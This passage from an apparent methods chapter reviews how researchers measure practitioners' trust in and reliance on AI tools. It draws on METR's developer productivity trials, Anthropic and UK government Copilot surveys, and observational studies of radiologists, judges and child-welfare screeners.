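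Many studies don't observe decisions and only correlate people's answers about trust with their answers about reliance. This creates a problem called *common-method variance*, in which two measures vary together partly because the researcher collected them in the same way. For example, people may have a habit of answering that affects both sets of questions, and this may have inflated the link between their opinions of office software and their reported use of it. Someone who has just written that she trusts a tool may also feel that she ought to say she uses it.

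A person's general readiness to give high answers can also exaggerate a real correlation between trust and reliance. Suppose trust (T) and reliance (R) correlate at .25, as trust and the agreement rate did for Spillner and colleagues, and this readiness (h) adds to both answers. Let T and R each have a variance of 1, and let h have a variance of 0.5 and be unrelated to either. The two answers then correlate at (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = .50, twice the true figure. If the researcher replaces reported reliance with an accurate record of R, the correlation falls to about .20, slightly below the true figure, because h now only adds noise to the trust score. A reader who saw .50 in one paper and .20 in another might look for a difference between the professions studied, although only the measure of reliance would differ.

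The problem grows when researchers build longer models in which, say, explanations improve understanding, understanding builds trust, and trust leads people to rely on the tool. If every part of the chain after the explanations comes from the same questionnaire, h can strengthen every link. The model may fit the data very well and still say little about what people do. Asking the questions on different days would help with passing moods, but not with a person's lasting tendency to give high answers. (Careless answers have the opposite effect and weaken correlations, so a figure from a single questionnaire isn't always too high.)

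In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who said they knew enough about universities to judge the students also reported more trust in the AI, but they did not follow it more often. Knowledgeable people may have thought better of the AI, perhaps because its predictions matched their own reasoning. Or people who rated themselves generously at the end of the study may have rated the AI generously too. Without the recorded decisions, readers could easily have concluded that knowledge of a subject makes people rely on AI more.

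### "I would notice if it was wrong"

Practitioners often tell interviewers that they would catch a tool's errors, but an experiment with physicians gives a reason to doubt this, even when the practitioners are wary of AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists were, if anything, sceptical of AI, since they rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label. Yet wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had.

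The radiologists' scepticism was probably sincere. But a doctor has to recognise that a particular recommendation is wrong to reject it, and a low opinion of AI in general isn't enough for her to do that. If she discounted all the advice equally, she would also lose the benefit of the correct advice.

Jones and colleagues tested a version of the idea that expertise is a better basis for the assurance. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. Students who said on a questionnaire that they enjoyed thinking hard resisted best, though the difference was small. Few of the students were advanced in any of the subjects, so specialists with twenty years' experience might do much better.

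People who had the right answer were somewhat harder to mislead when they were more confident in it. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a language model arguing for a wrong answer would persuade about 82 percent of people who were 50 percent confident in the right answer, and about 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. Confidence was also a poor sign that people were right, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

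The puzzles were chosen because people find them difficult, and a doctor's confidence in a familiar diagnosis is surely more reliable. But when she says she would catch an error, she is predicting how she would do when something plausible contradicts her. She may have met few such cases, and she would not know how many she got wrong unless someone later told her the right answer.

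## Reported and measured gains from AI

A practitioner who says that an AI tool saves her an hour a day may know how long her work took with the tool, but she has to guess how long it would have taken without it. The guess gets harder the longer she has the tool, because she has fewer recent memories of working without it. It is harder still if the tool has changed which work she does.

The best evidence on how well people judge how much AI helps them comes from software development. A developer can describe a task before starting it, time the work and have a colleague check the result, so researchers can randomly choose which tasks she may use AI for and then compare the times. Decisions about cases are harder to study this way. A child-welfare agency could time its screeners, but a faster decision about a family isn't necessarily better, and the agency may not learn for a year whether it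 was. If developers misjudge how much AI helps them, we have reason to doubt doctors' and screeners' estimates too, but we can't tell from this how far off those estimates are.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported a randomised trial that they ran at METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects (software whose code is public), to which they had contributed for five years on average. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, usually with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked like this:

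1. The developers listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as bugs to fix.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on the task. If they could, they were free not to.
4. They did the work, usually recording their screens, and reported how long it had taken, including any changes after a colleague's review.
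5. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times overall.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' average prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' average prediction | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
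| Measured change | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026). Even at the lower end, the developers' estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable.

The measured figure comes from a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

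The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not, and the percentage change is exp(β) − 1. Including the forecast corrects for harder tasks landing in one group by chance. The tasks where AI was allowed were forecast to be slightly harder, and without the correction the estimated slowdown would have been 34 percent.

The task times were also self-reported. To check them, Becker and colleagues recalculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings. They got 25 percent, compared with 24 percent from the reported times on the same tasks, so any errors in the reported times were about the same with and without AI.

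This suggests that the developers mainly misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, a developer who believes AI saved 20 percent of the time must think it would have taken about 149 minutes by hand, whereas the trial implies 100.

The developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time on average, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of task times correlated with the actual times at .64 with AI and .59 without. They also had some idea of where AI would help most. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was greater on tasks where they expected to save less.

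Perhaps they didn't notice because the work felt easier. The screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and someone who judges speed by effort could easily mistake easier work for faster work. Another developer noticed no difference in effort, so this can't be the whole explanation. After the study, 69 percent kept using Cursor, but that is poor evidence that it saved them time. They may still have thought it was faster, or been happy to give up some speed for an easier day.

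Self-reports can also mislead researchers. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor was about 25 percent faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After the paper came out, a second developer told the team that he had misreported his experience on the questionnaire and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks moved the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero.

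The 19 percent slowdown is now a historical result, measured with tools from early 2025 and people who knew their projects extremely well. Even then, Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slowed down most developers. The misjudgment may also depend on the size of the effect, since people can easily mistake a modest slowdown for a modest gain but would find it much harder to get the direction wrong when a tool does a day's work in an hour.

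### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. For the original developers, the estimated change in task time was −18 percent, with an interval from −38 to +9. For the new developers, it was −4 percent, with an interval from −15 to +9. Both estimates suggest a gain, but both intervals include zero.

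METR does not think these figures are a good guide to how much AI was helping. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. Using AI for everything would reduce her total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30 percent. But if she submits only the six because she is unwilling to do the other four by hand, the trial will show no saving. The coin flip can't correct this because she chooses which tasks to submit before the flip.

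Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also made people choosier.

Another problem was that developers increasingly used *agents*, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. They often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. This could bias the result either way, depending on whether they counted the time spent waiting.

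METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound. It thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Self-reports may therefore now be closer to the truth than the experiment. If AI saved developers 40 percent of their time across all their work, a developer who claimed 50 percent would be wrong by 10 percentage points, while the trial's estimate of 4 percent would be wrong by 36. But nobody knows the real figure, and the reasons for thinking it is high come partly from the developers themselves. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. He was guessing about work he didn't do, and developers' guesses of this kind were wrong in the first trial.

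It is easier to believe developers when they say they withheld tasks, because they were describing their own recent conduct and admitting to something that made them less useful to the researchers. Those who turned down paid work also showed that they badly wanted to keep using AI. That doesn't establish how much time it saved them, since most of the developers in the first trial kept using their AI editor after the study, even though AI had slowed them down on average.

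Trials of decision aids could have a similar problem if practitioners have to volunteer or can choose which cases to include. Child-protection workers don't choose which families people report, so Grimon and Mills could assign the score at random among the families that came in.

### Value and speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made what they produced. The median answer for speed was three times. For value, it was between 1.4 and two times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

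Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because people take on new work once it takes less time. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, her week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, which makes her 156 ÷ 40 = 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth only as much as what she would otherwise have done in those four hours, the value of her week hasn't changed.

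METR wants to know how much AI speeds up AI research. It considers value a closer measure of this than speed, though it admits that value is vaguer and harder for people to judge. A speed figure could understate the benefit if AI lets someone do important work that she couldn't have done before.

In its survey, METR asked about value in three ways to compare the answers. One question was how long respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was what fraction of the value they could have delivered without it. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should answer that they could have delivered about half its value. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, though the value measures were moderately correlated. METR removed ten of the 359 original respondents because their answers contained too many anomalies.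 About two-thirds of respondents had at least one anomaly, most often a breakdown of working time that couldn't add up.

The median survey respondent thought that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this fits what the developers in its first trial had believed, since a 24 percent cut in task time would make them 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32 times as fast. But their measured speed with AI was 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 times their speed without it. The survey covered other people and asked about value rather than speed, so its respondents may have been right about themselves, but the match with the developers' mistaken beliefs is no evidence of that.

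METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the first trial may have led them to correct their estimates, or to give too much weight to a result about older tools. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If that explanation is right, knowing about the research can change the gains people report even when AI helps them as much as before.

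METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had produced public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what AI could do didn't match its own experience. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two had given too little information to judge. Extreme answers are the most likely to be exaggerated, so these seven cases don't show how accurate ordinary answers are.

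As a separate check, the survey asked how much salary people would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29 percent, but METR treats this as weak evidence of large gains because nobody had to pay, some people said they would give up more than their whole estimated salary, and employers get most of the benefit of extra work. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, which would at least give their answers consequences.

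All these figures come from the roughly 2 percent of people METR emailed who responded. They may have had particularly strong views about AI.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it made them 50 percent more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28 and 20 percent, so the apparent growth depends on how well they remembered that year.

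Anthropic's records also show that the number of code changes accepted per engineer per day rose by 67 percent when its engineers adopted Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic says this "roughly corroborates" the survey, but the two figures measure different things. People can split the same work into more changes, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed. Becker and colleagues had developers define their tasks before randomization because counts like this can rise without anyone being more productive.

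Some of the reported gain may also have come from less important work. Staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including "nice-to-haves" such as interactive dashboards. If 59 percent of their work involved Claude, this extra work was about 16 percent of all their work. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count the time such tasks would have taken by hand, which would exaggerate the gain, as with the website.

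Anthropic acknowledges that developers in METR's first trial overestimated their gains, but argues that its own staff avoid this problem by not giving Claude the kinds of tasks that slowed those developers down. This may well have helped, but the developers in the trial were also free not to use AI, and they still lost time on average. Anthropic also recognises that respondents to its survey may have overstated the benefit, because the survey was not anonymous and they all worked for the company that makes Claude.

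### Office work in the British government

Several British government departments have tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, mostly measuring its benefits by asking staff. A cross-government trial with 20,000 civil servants reported a saving of 26 minutes a day. According to a UK government press release, the trial's figures come from participants' own estimates.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those from 2,535 colleagues without a licence, to avoid relying on users' guesses about a day without Copilot. After adjusting for differences such as job and grade, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. But the department had no measurements from before the trial and didn't assign licences at random. People keen to have Copilot may already have worked faster, or may have given more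 generous answers about how long their work took.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) combined self-reports with timed work. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department analysed 300 diaries. It then watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and an analyst scored the results for accuracy without knowing who had used Copilot.

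The department adjusted the diary figures for work that staff didn't use or would not otherwise have done. Suppose someone spends half an hour making an image with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The unadjusted saving is 1.5 hours, but if she made the image only because she had Copilot, the department counts it as a loss of half an hour. With the adjustment, the average for generating images fell from 1.5 hours saved to half an hour lost. The adjustment is harsh because it treats all new work as worthless, but the original figure assumes that every new image was needed.

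| Task | Diary: hours saved | After adjustment | Timed with Copilot | Timed without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The timed columns are in minutes and seconds. With only 11 people, one slow or unusually skilled person could change any of these averages. The timed tasks also had to fit into an hour, so the size of their savings can't be compared with the size of those in the diaries.

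Copilot was faster for summaries and emails in both the diaries and the timed tasks, though barely so for emails. People also made slides faster with Copilot in the timed sessions, and staff reported the same in their diaries before the department adjusted their figures. The adjusted diaries showed no saving, which the department sees as conflicting with the timed sessions. Much of the reported saving disappeared when the department discounted slides that nobody used, and the low accuracy scores suggest why staff might have thrown some away.

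The results for data analysis are harder to reconcile. The diaries showed a saving both before and after the adjustment, but in the timed sessions people with Copilot took over four minutes longer and produced less accurate work. If staff made similar mistakes at their desks without noticing, they would have recorded the time they saved but not the errors. Copilot could then have seemed faster than it was, because they spent no time correcting those errors.

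## Observing practitioners at work

The Department for Business and Trade watched people use Copilot, but on tasks the department had set. A researcher who wants to know how practitioners use a tool on their own cases can watch them at their workplace. She can do this in several ways, which record different things.

| Method | What the researcher does | What it shows best |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnography | Spends months or years at a workplace, watching, talking to people and collecting documents | How a tool fits into the routines and rules of the place |
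| Shadowing | Follows one practitioner through a day or a shift | The order of her work, including interruptions |
| Contextual inquiry | Watches her work and asks about what she has just done | Her reasons, while the case is still in front of her |
| Think-aloud | Asks her to say what is going through her mind as she decides | What she is attending to, and when |
| Screen recording | Captures everything on her display | What she opened, typed and changed |
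| Eye tracking | Uses a camera to estimate where she is looking | What she looked at, in what order and for how long |

Suppose a family doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. A researcher shadowing her could see whether she reads the draft before signing it, which she may not remember accurately by the evening. A screen recording would show every word she corrected. If the draft gives the wrong dose and she signs it anyway, an eye tracker could show whether she looked at the dose, but not whether she took it in, because people can look straight at something without noticing it.

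### One decision, step by step

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched the radiologists for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses.

One of the hospital's AI tools estimated a child's *bone age*, a measure of how mature the skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand. Doctors use bone age to help decide whether a child who is growing slowly needs hormone injections. This is how a radiologist whom the paper calls Dr. D handled one case (the screens in step 1 looked the same for every bone-age case):

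1. She opens the case. The X-ray appears on the centre monitor and a draft report on the side monitor, where the AI tool has already filled in its estimate.
2. She compares the X-ray with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age, and puts the child between 8 and 9.
3. She reads the AI's estimate, which is between 9 and 10 and closer to 10.
4. She cocks her head, sighs and says she is going to try to find out why it gave that answer.
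5. She looks at the same X-ray and the same textbook again.
6. She decides that the tool has overestimated, and keeps her answer.

A week later, she would probably tell an interviewer that she had formed her own view, found that the AI disagreed, checked, and stayed with her answer. This would all be true, but the interviewer wouldn't learn that she had checked the AI's estimate only by going back to the evidence for her own, which was unlikely to tell her anything new.

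The interviewer also wouldn't learn that the AI's estimate was on the side monitor before the radiologist had formed a view. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the radiologists as forming an opinion before looking at the AI's result, but someone sitting beside a doctor can't tell exactly where she is looking. An eye tracker could have shown whether she glanced at the side monitor during step 2.

### Three departments

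Urbanside also had AI tools that marked suspicious spots on chest CT scans and on mammograms. None of the three tools gave reasons for its results. Radiologists in all three departments looked at the results, but Lebovitz and colleagues found that only the chest radiologists regularly took them into account in their diagnoses. Everyone would have appeared to use AI if the researchers had only counted how often radiologists opened the results.

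When the AI tool for chest scans marked a spot that radiologists had passed over, they would zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring images, change the contrast and look at older scans. Dr. T, for example, rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool stopped working one afternoon, Dr. V messaged a technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She eventually and reluctantly wrote her report without the AI's results. During an outage like this, an observer can see how a practitioner decides without the tool, instead of asking her to imagine it in an interview.

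The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their tool often marked spots that they had already judged harmless, and they usually dismissed these after a cursory look. The bone-age tool's results roughly matched the radiologists' in only about a third of cases, and the radiologists rarely changed their answers when the results differed.

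Lebovitz and colleagues found no significant differences between the departments in attitudes towards AI, so a survey about AI in general would probably have missed the difference in how they used it. But their opinions of their own tools differed. A chest radiologist called the CT tool "mission-critical", while a breast radiologist complained that the mammogram tool wasn't helping anybody. Both comments matched how their departments used the tools, so a good interviewer could have learned of the difference quickly by asking about each tool.

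Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the departments differed because of how far the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much they could investigate using their images. These reasons are plausible, but the departments also dealt with different conditions and used different tools, and three departments are too few to separate so many possible causes.

The paper also argues that when professionals don't engage with an AI's results, the arrangement is much closer to automation than it looks. But the breast and bone-age radiologists it describes mostly ignored the results, so they were deciding much as they would have without AI. The argument would be right if they had accepted the results without thinking.

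### Courts and newsrooms

Observation is particularly useful where managers like to say that everyone uses a tool. Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then began studying four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she found that managers often described their organisations as modern and "data-driven", while the people who worked there used the tools much less than this suggested.

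Editorial managers had every employee's computer equipped with Chartbeat, a program that measures how many people read each article. In some of the newsrooms, staff writers didn't use such programs, and some avoided them on principle. In the courts, many judges and prosecutors didn't use the tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date.

Stanford News illustrates this by quoting a writer who found the statistics stressful and a former prosecutor who preferred to look at "actual behaviors". These are self-reports, though. Chartbeat also doesn't recommend a decision, so a writer who ignores it isn't rejecting advice the way a judge might.

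Researchers can learn a lot about non-use with very little observation, as a case from Pennsylvania shows. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) asked judges about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. The tool calculates a defendant's risk of reconviction from facts such as age and previous convictions, but it doesn't show judges a score. If the risk is low or high, the form that judges receive at sentencing is marked "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise, it is marked "NA".

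Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, along with three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. For direct observation, she visited two courthouses and spent time with staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting whether they ordered a report.

One judge told Pruss within ten seconds that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". The judges may have been overstating their independence, but several asked her to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared, so those judges are unlikely to have been following it deliberately. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe the tool was in use in their county.

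Another judge mentioned that they were attending an online training session in the background while talking to Pruss. If she had asked how judges learn about new tools, this judge could have truthfully answered that they attend training. The judge's multitasking gave her a better idea of how much they might learn from it.

The best evidence that the tool made little difference is the sentencing commission's own analysis, which found no change in how often judges ordered reports. This isn't conclusive, because the overall rate could stay the same if judges ordered more reports on low- or high-risk defendants and fewer on everyone else. In interviews, Pruss found two reasons the tool made little difference. Many judges already had settled habits about ordering reports, and nearly half didn't find the reports useful.

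Researchers who study only judges may also miss the influence of other people in the courtroom. For *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) observed pretrial hearings and interviewed defence lawyers and prosecutors. She objects that research on judges and risk scores often focuses on judges' personal characteristics and attitudes and omits the laws and procedures that limit how they can act on a score. An observer at a hearing can also see whether a defence lawyer brings up a low score and whether the prosecutor disputes it, which a judge might not mention when describing the hearing.

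Long periods of observation can reveal work that people may not think of as using AI. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), based on a two-year ethnography at a child-welfare agency, describes caseworkers doing what it calls *repair work*, the extra labour of sorting out decisions and procedures that the agency's algorithms had disrupted. A caseworker might not mention this work if an interviewer asked whether she trusted the algorithm, and a record of her final decisions wouldn't show it.

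### Physicians thinking aloud

In an experiment using scans from real patients, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while deciding whether each of three patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. The participants were 68 novices, more than half of them still medical students, and 12 experienced radiologists. For the first patient, they had only a CT scan. For the other two, they also had lung measurements and advice from an AI system, which was right for one patient and wrong for the other. The researchers had prepared the advice themselves but told participants that it was 90 percent accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

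In the main group of 47 novices, 77 percent were right without AI, 90 percent with correct advice and 55 percent with wrong advice. Recordings of what they said show how the wrong advice misled them. Of the 44 novices whose results with wrong advice counted, 36 formed the correct view at first, but only 24 gave the correct diagnosis in the end, so at least 12 must have given up the right answer. The final diagnoses alone would have shown 20 mistakes, without separating these novices from those who were wrong from the start.

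Participant 20, for example, thought the patient had COPD, then saw that the AI disagreed. She reasoned that she was no expert on the disease and went with the AI, though she said that in a real clinic she would ask an expert. Participant 11 compromised by diagnosing emphysema, a kind of lung damage that is often a sign of COPD. This let him accept that the patient was ill without contradicting the AI.

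Having physicians think aloud also shows whether they reached a correct decision for good reasons. Participants 17 and 18 both rejected wrong advice from the AI. Participant 18 rechecked the scan and her own reasoning before she decided that the AI was mistaken. Participant 17 thought one measurement had misled the AI, although there was nothing wrong with that measurement. She could have explained away correct advice just as easily. Physicians who did this were about as confident in their decisions as those who had weighed both sides, so asking how sure they felt wouldn't have revealed the difference. A hospital's count of correct overrides wouldn't have revealed it either, because both women were right to reject the advice.

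The experienced radiologists were more likely than the novices to ignore advice that contradicted them, even when it was right. Jussupow and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, but with only 12 radiologists, they were unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large.

In eight cases, novices reported they hadn't seen the AI's advice, and the researchers excluded these cases. A log would have recorded that the system displayed the advice every time. Another participant said she was trying not to look at the advice, to avoid being distracted. Eye tracking could have been used to check both claims.

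### How watching changes the work

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching. Hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an auditor. Practitioners who use AI may be particularly wary of observers. Pruss describes research by Christin and by the sociologist Sarah Brayne in which legal professionals and police officers worried that new technology could be used to monitor their performance. Some responded by stalling or by making the system's data useless. They might be just as uncooperative with an observer they suspected of reporting to management.

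At Urbanside, doctors were supposed to form their own view before looking at the AI's result. The researchers saw them do this, but a doctor who usually looks early might wait when someone is watching. Being watched is less likely to explain why the breast radiologists dismissed the AI's marks so quickly, since a careful look would have made a better impression, though some may have wanted to show that they didn't need a machine. It is also unlikely to explain the difference between the departments, because the researchers watched all three.

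Observers usually try to reduce their effect on people's behavior by staying until people get used to them. A radiologist with 100 patients to see would find it hard to keep behaving differently for months. But a long stay doesn't show how much of the effect remains. To find out, a hospital could use its logs to compare how often the same radiologists changed their diagnoses on days with and without an observer.

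Researchers can also hide which encounter is the test. In the study of pharmacists that Adams and colleagues reviewed, actors posed as patients. Hiding the test is much harder at a child-welfare hotline, where an invented report could send an investigator looking for a family that doesn't exist.

Russo and colleagues found that thinking aloud can change people's decisions. Jussupow and colleagues had everyone think aloud on every case, so they can't tell how the same physicians would have done in silence. Their comparison of right and wrong advice is less affected by this problem, because participants thought aloud in both conditions. But if talking made them reason more carefully than usual, wrong advice could do more harm in an ordinary clinic than it did in the experiment. The standard check is to have a second group decide the same cases silently.

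The researchers at Urbanside often didn't have to ask anyone to think aloud, because the radiologists were already explaining their reasoning to students. These explanations are less artificial than ones given at a researcher's request, though a radiologist may search a scan more thoroughly in front of students than alone at the end of a shift.

### What an observer doesn't get to see

The organisations that let observers in may be unusual. Urbanside is a well-funded hospital with leading specialists, and Lebovitz and colleagues suspect that hospitals with fewer resources are more likely to use AI without engaging with its results. More time at Urbanside wouldn't show whether they are right, and researchers who visit several organisations, as Christin did, usually have less time at each.

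An observer may also leave before anything goes seriously wrong. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 500 cases. Someone who watches 100 cases has an 82 percent chance of seeing none (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and someone who watches 1,000 has about a 14 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, an observer who sees no mistakes in *n* independent cases can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3 percent after 100 cases and 0.3 percent after 1,000.

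An observer would also have to recognise the mistake. Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the breast radiologists were right to dismiss the AI's marks, because they lacked full information about the patients' later health. Jussupow and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing clear cases and planting the wrong advice, but this meant they couldn't watch physicians at their normal work.

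An observer who sees the whole decision still has to infer what the practitioner was thinking. If a radiologist opens the AI's result, pauses for four seconds and moves on, she may have considered it and rejected it, or she may have been thinking about the next patient. Lebovitz and colleagues addressed this by asking radiologists during the workday. Of their 33 interviews, 21 were informal conversations while the radiologists worked or took a short break, sometimes about a case they had just seen. This is close to contextual inquiry, and it leaves little time for forgetting. But a radiologist can still be wrong about how much the AI influenced her, and being asked why she dismissed one of its marks may make her look longer at the next.

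## Logs and decision records

A hospital that wants to know how its radiologists respond to an AI tool's marks can have someone observe a few of them for months, or it can examine the computer logs for all of them. The logs cover night shifts and rare mistakes that an observer would probably miss. But the system's designers chose what to record, often to meet billing or legal requirements, and may have left out what a researcher needs.

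### What a useful log contains

For research on AI-assisted decisions, a log should have six entries for each case.

| Entry | What a researcher can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The advice as it appeared on the screen | What the practitioner was responding to |
| Whether and when she opened it | Whether it could have influenced her |
| How long she spent on it | Whether she had time to read it |
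| Her judgement before she saw it | Whether it changed her mind |
| Her final decision | Whether she ended up agreeing with it |
| What happened afterwards | Whether the advice was right |

Most workplace logs lack the fourth entry, the person's judgement before seeing the score. A call screener has no reason to type a recommendation before she runs the score, so the county's records contain only the score and her decision. If she sent an investigator to a family that scored 19, she may have planned to before seeing the score, so researchers can't count the agreement as reliance. Making her record an initial judgement could change her decisions, as it did in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

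Logs also don't record what people do outside the system. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to sort users' replies to chatbots in two large collections of conversations. In 28.7 percent of the 368,644 exchanges where there was something to check, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The rest count as "accepting", but the records don't show whether a user clicked on a source or looked the answer up in another window. A user who checked every answer elsewhere and found them all correct would therefore be counted as accepting.

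Researchers have three main ways to study reliance without initial judgements. They can compare decisions from before and after a tool was introduced, compare cases just above and just below a score cutoff, or study cases where a fault made the score wrong. All three use decisions on similar cases in place of the missing judgement, so, like a randomised trial, they show only a tool's average effect.

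### Before and after a tool arrives

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the Allegheny hotline's decisions in the 19 months before the county introduced its score with those in the 17 months after. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice about those. This left 11,802 calls.

Screeners referred about 45 percent of calls for investigation in both periods, probably because the county investigates as many families as its staff can handle. But the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among calls that deserved the "mandatory screen-in" label, and fell among calls with low and moderate scores.

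Screeners agreed with the label in 71 percent of these cases in the second period, but they had already been screening in 58 percent of such calls without a score, so the tool appears to account for at most about 13 of the 71 points. Someone with records from only the second period could not have made this comparison.

Anything else that changed in August 2016 could have contributed. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the kinds of calls at that time, and the rise began in the month the tool arrived. A safer method is to add a comparison group that the tool didn't affect. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) does this for criminal sentencing in Virginia.

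Since July 2002, courts across Virginia have used a points checklist for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. If the score is below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative could be probation instead of jail, or a short jail term instead of prison, and the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

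The method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change among ineligible defendants from the change among eligible ones. Suppose the share of eligible defendants who go to jail or prison falls from 70 to 66 percent after the tool arrives, while the share among ineligible defendants falls from 80 to 77 percent. Courts were apparently becoming more lenient anyway, so the estimated effect of the tool is −4 − (−3) = −1 percentage point. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

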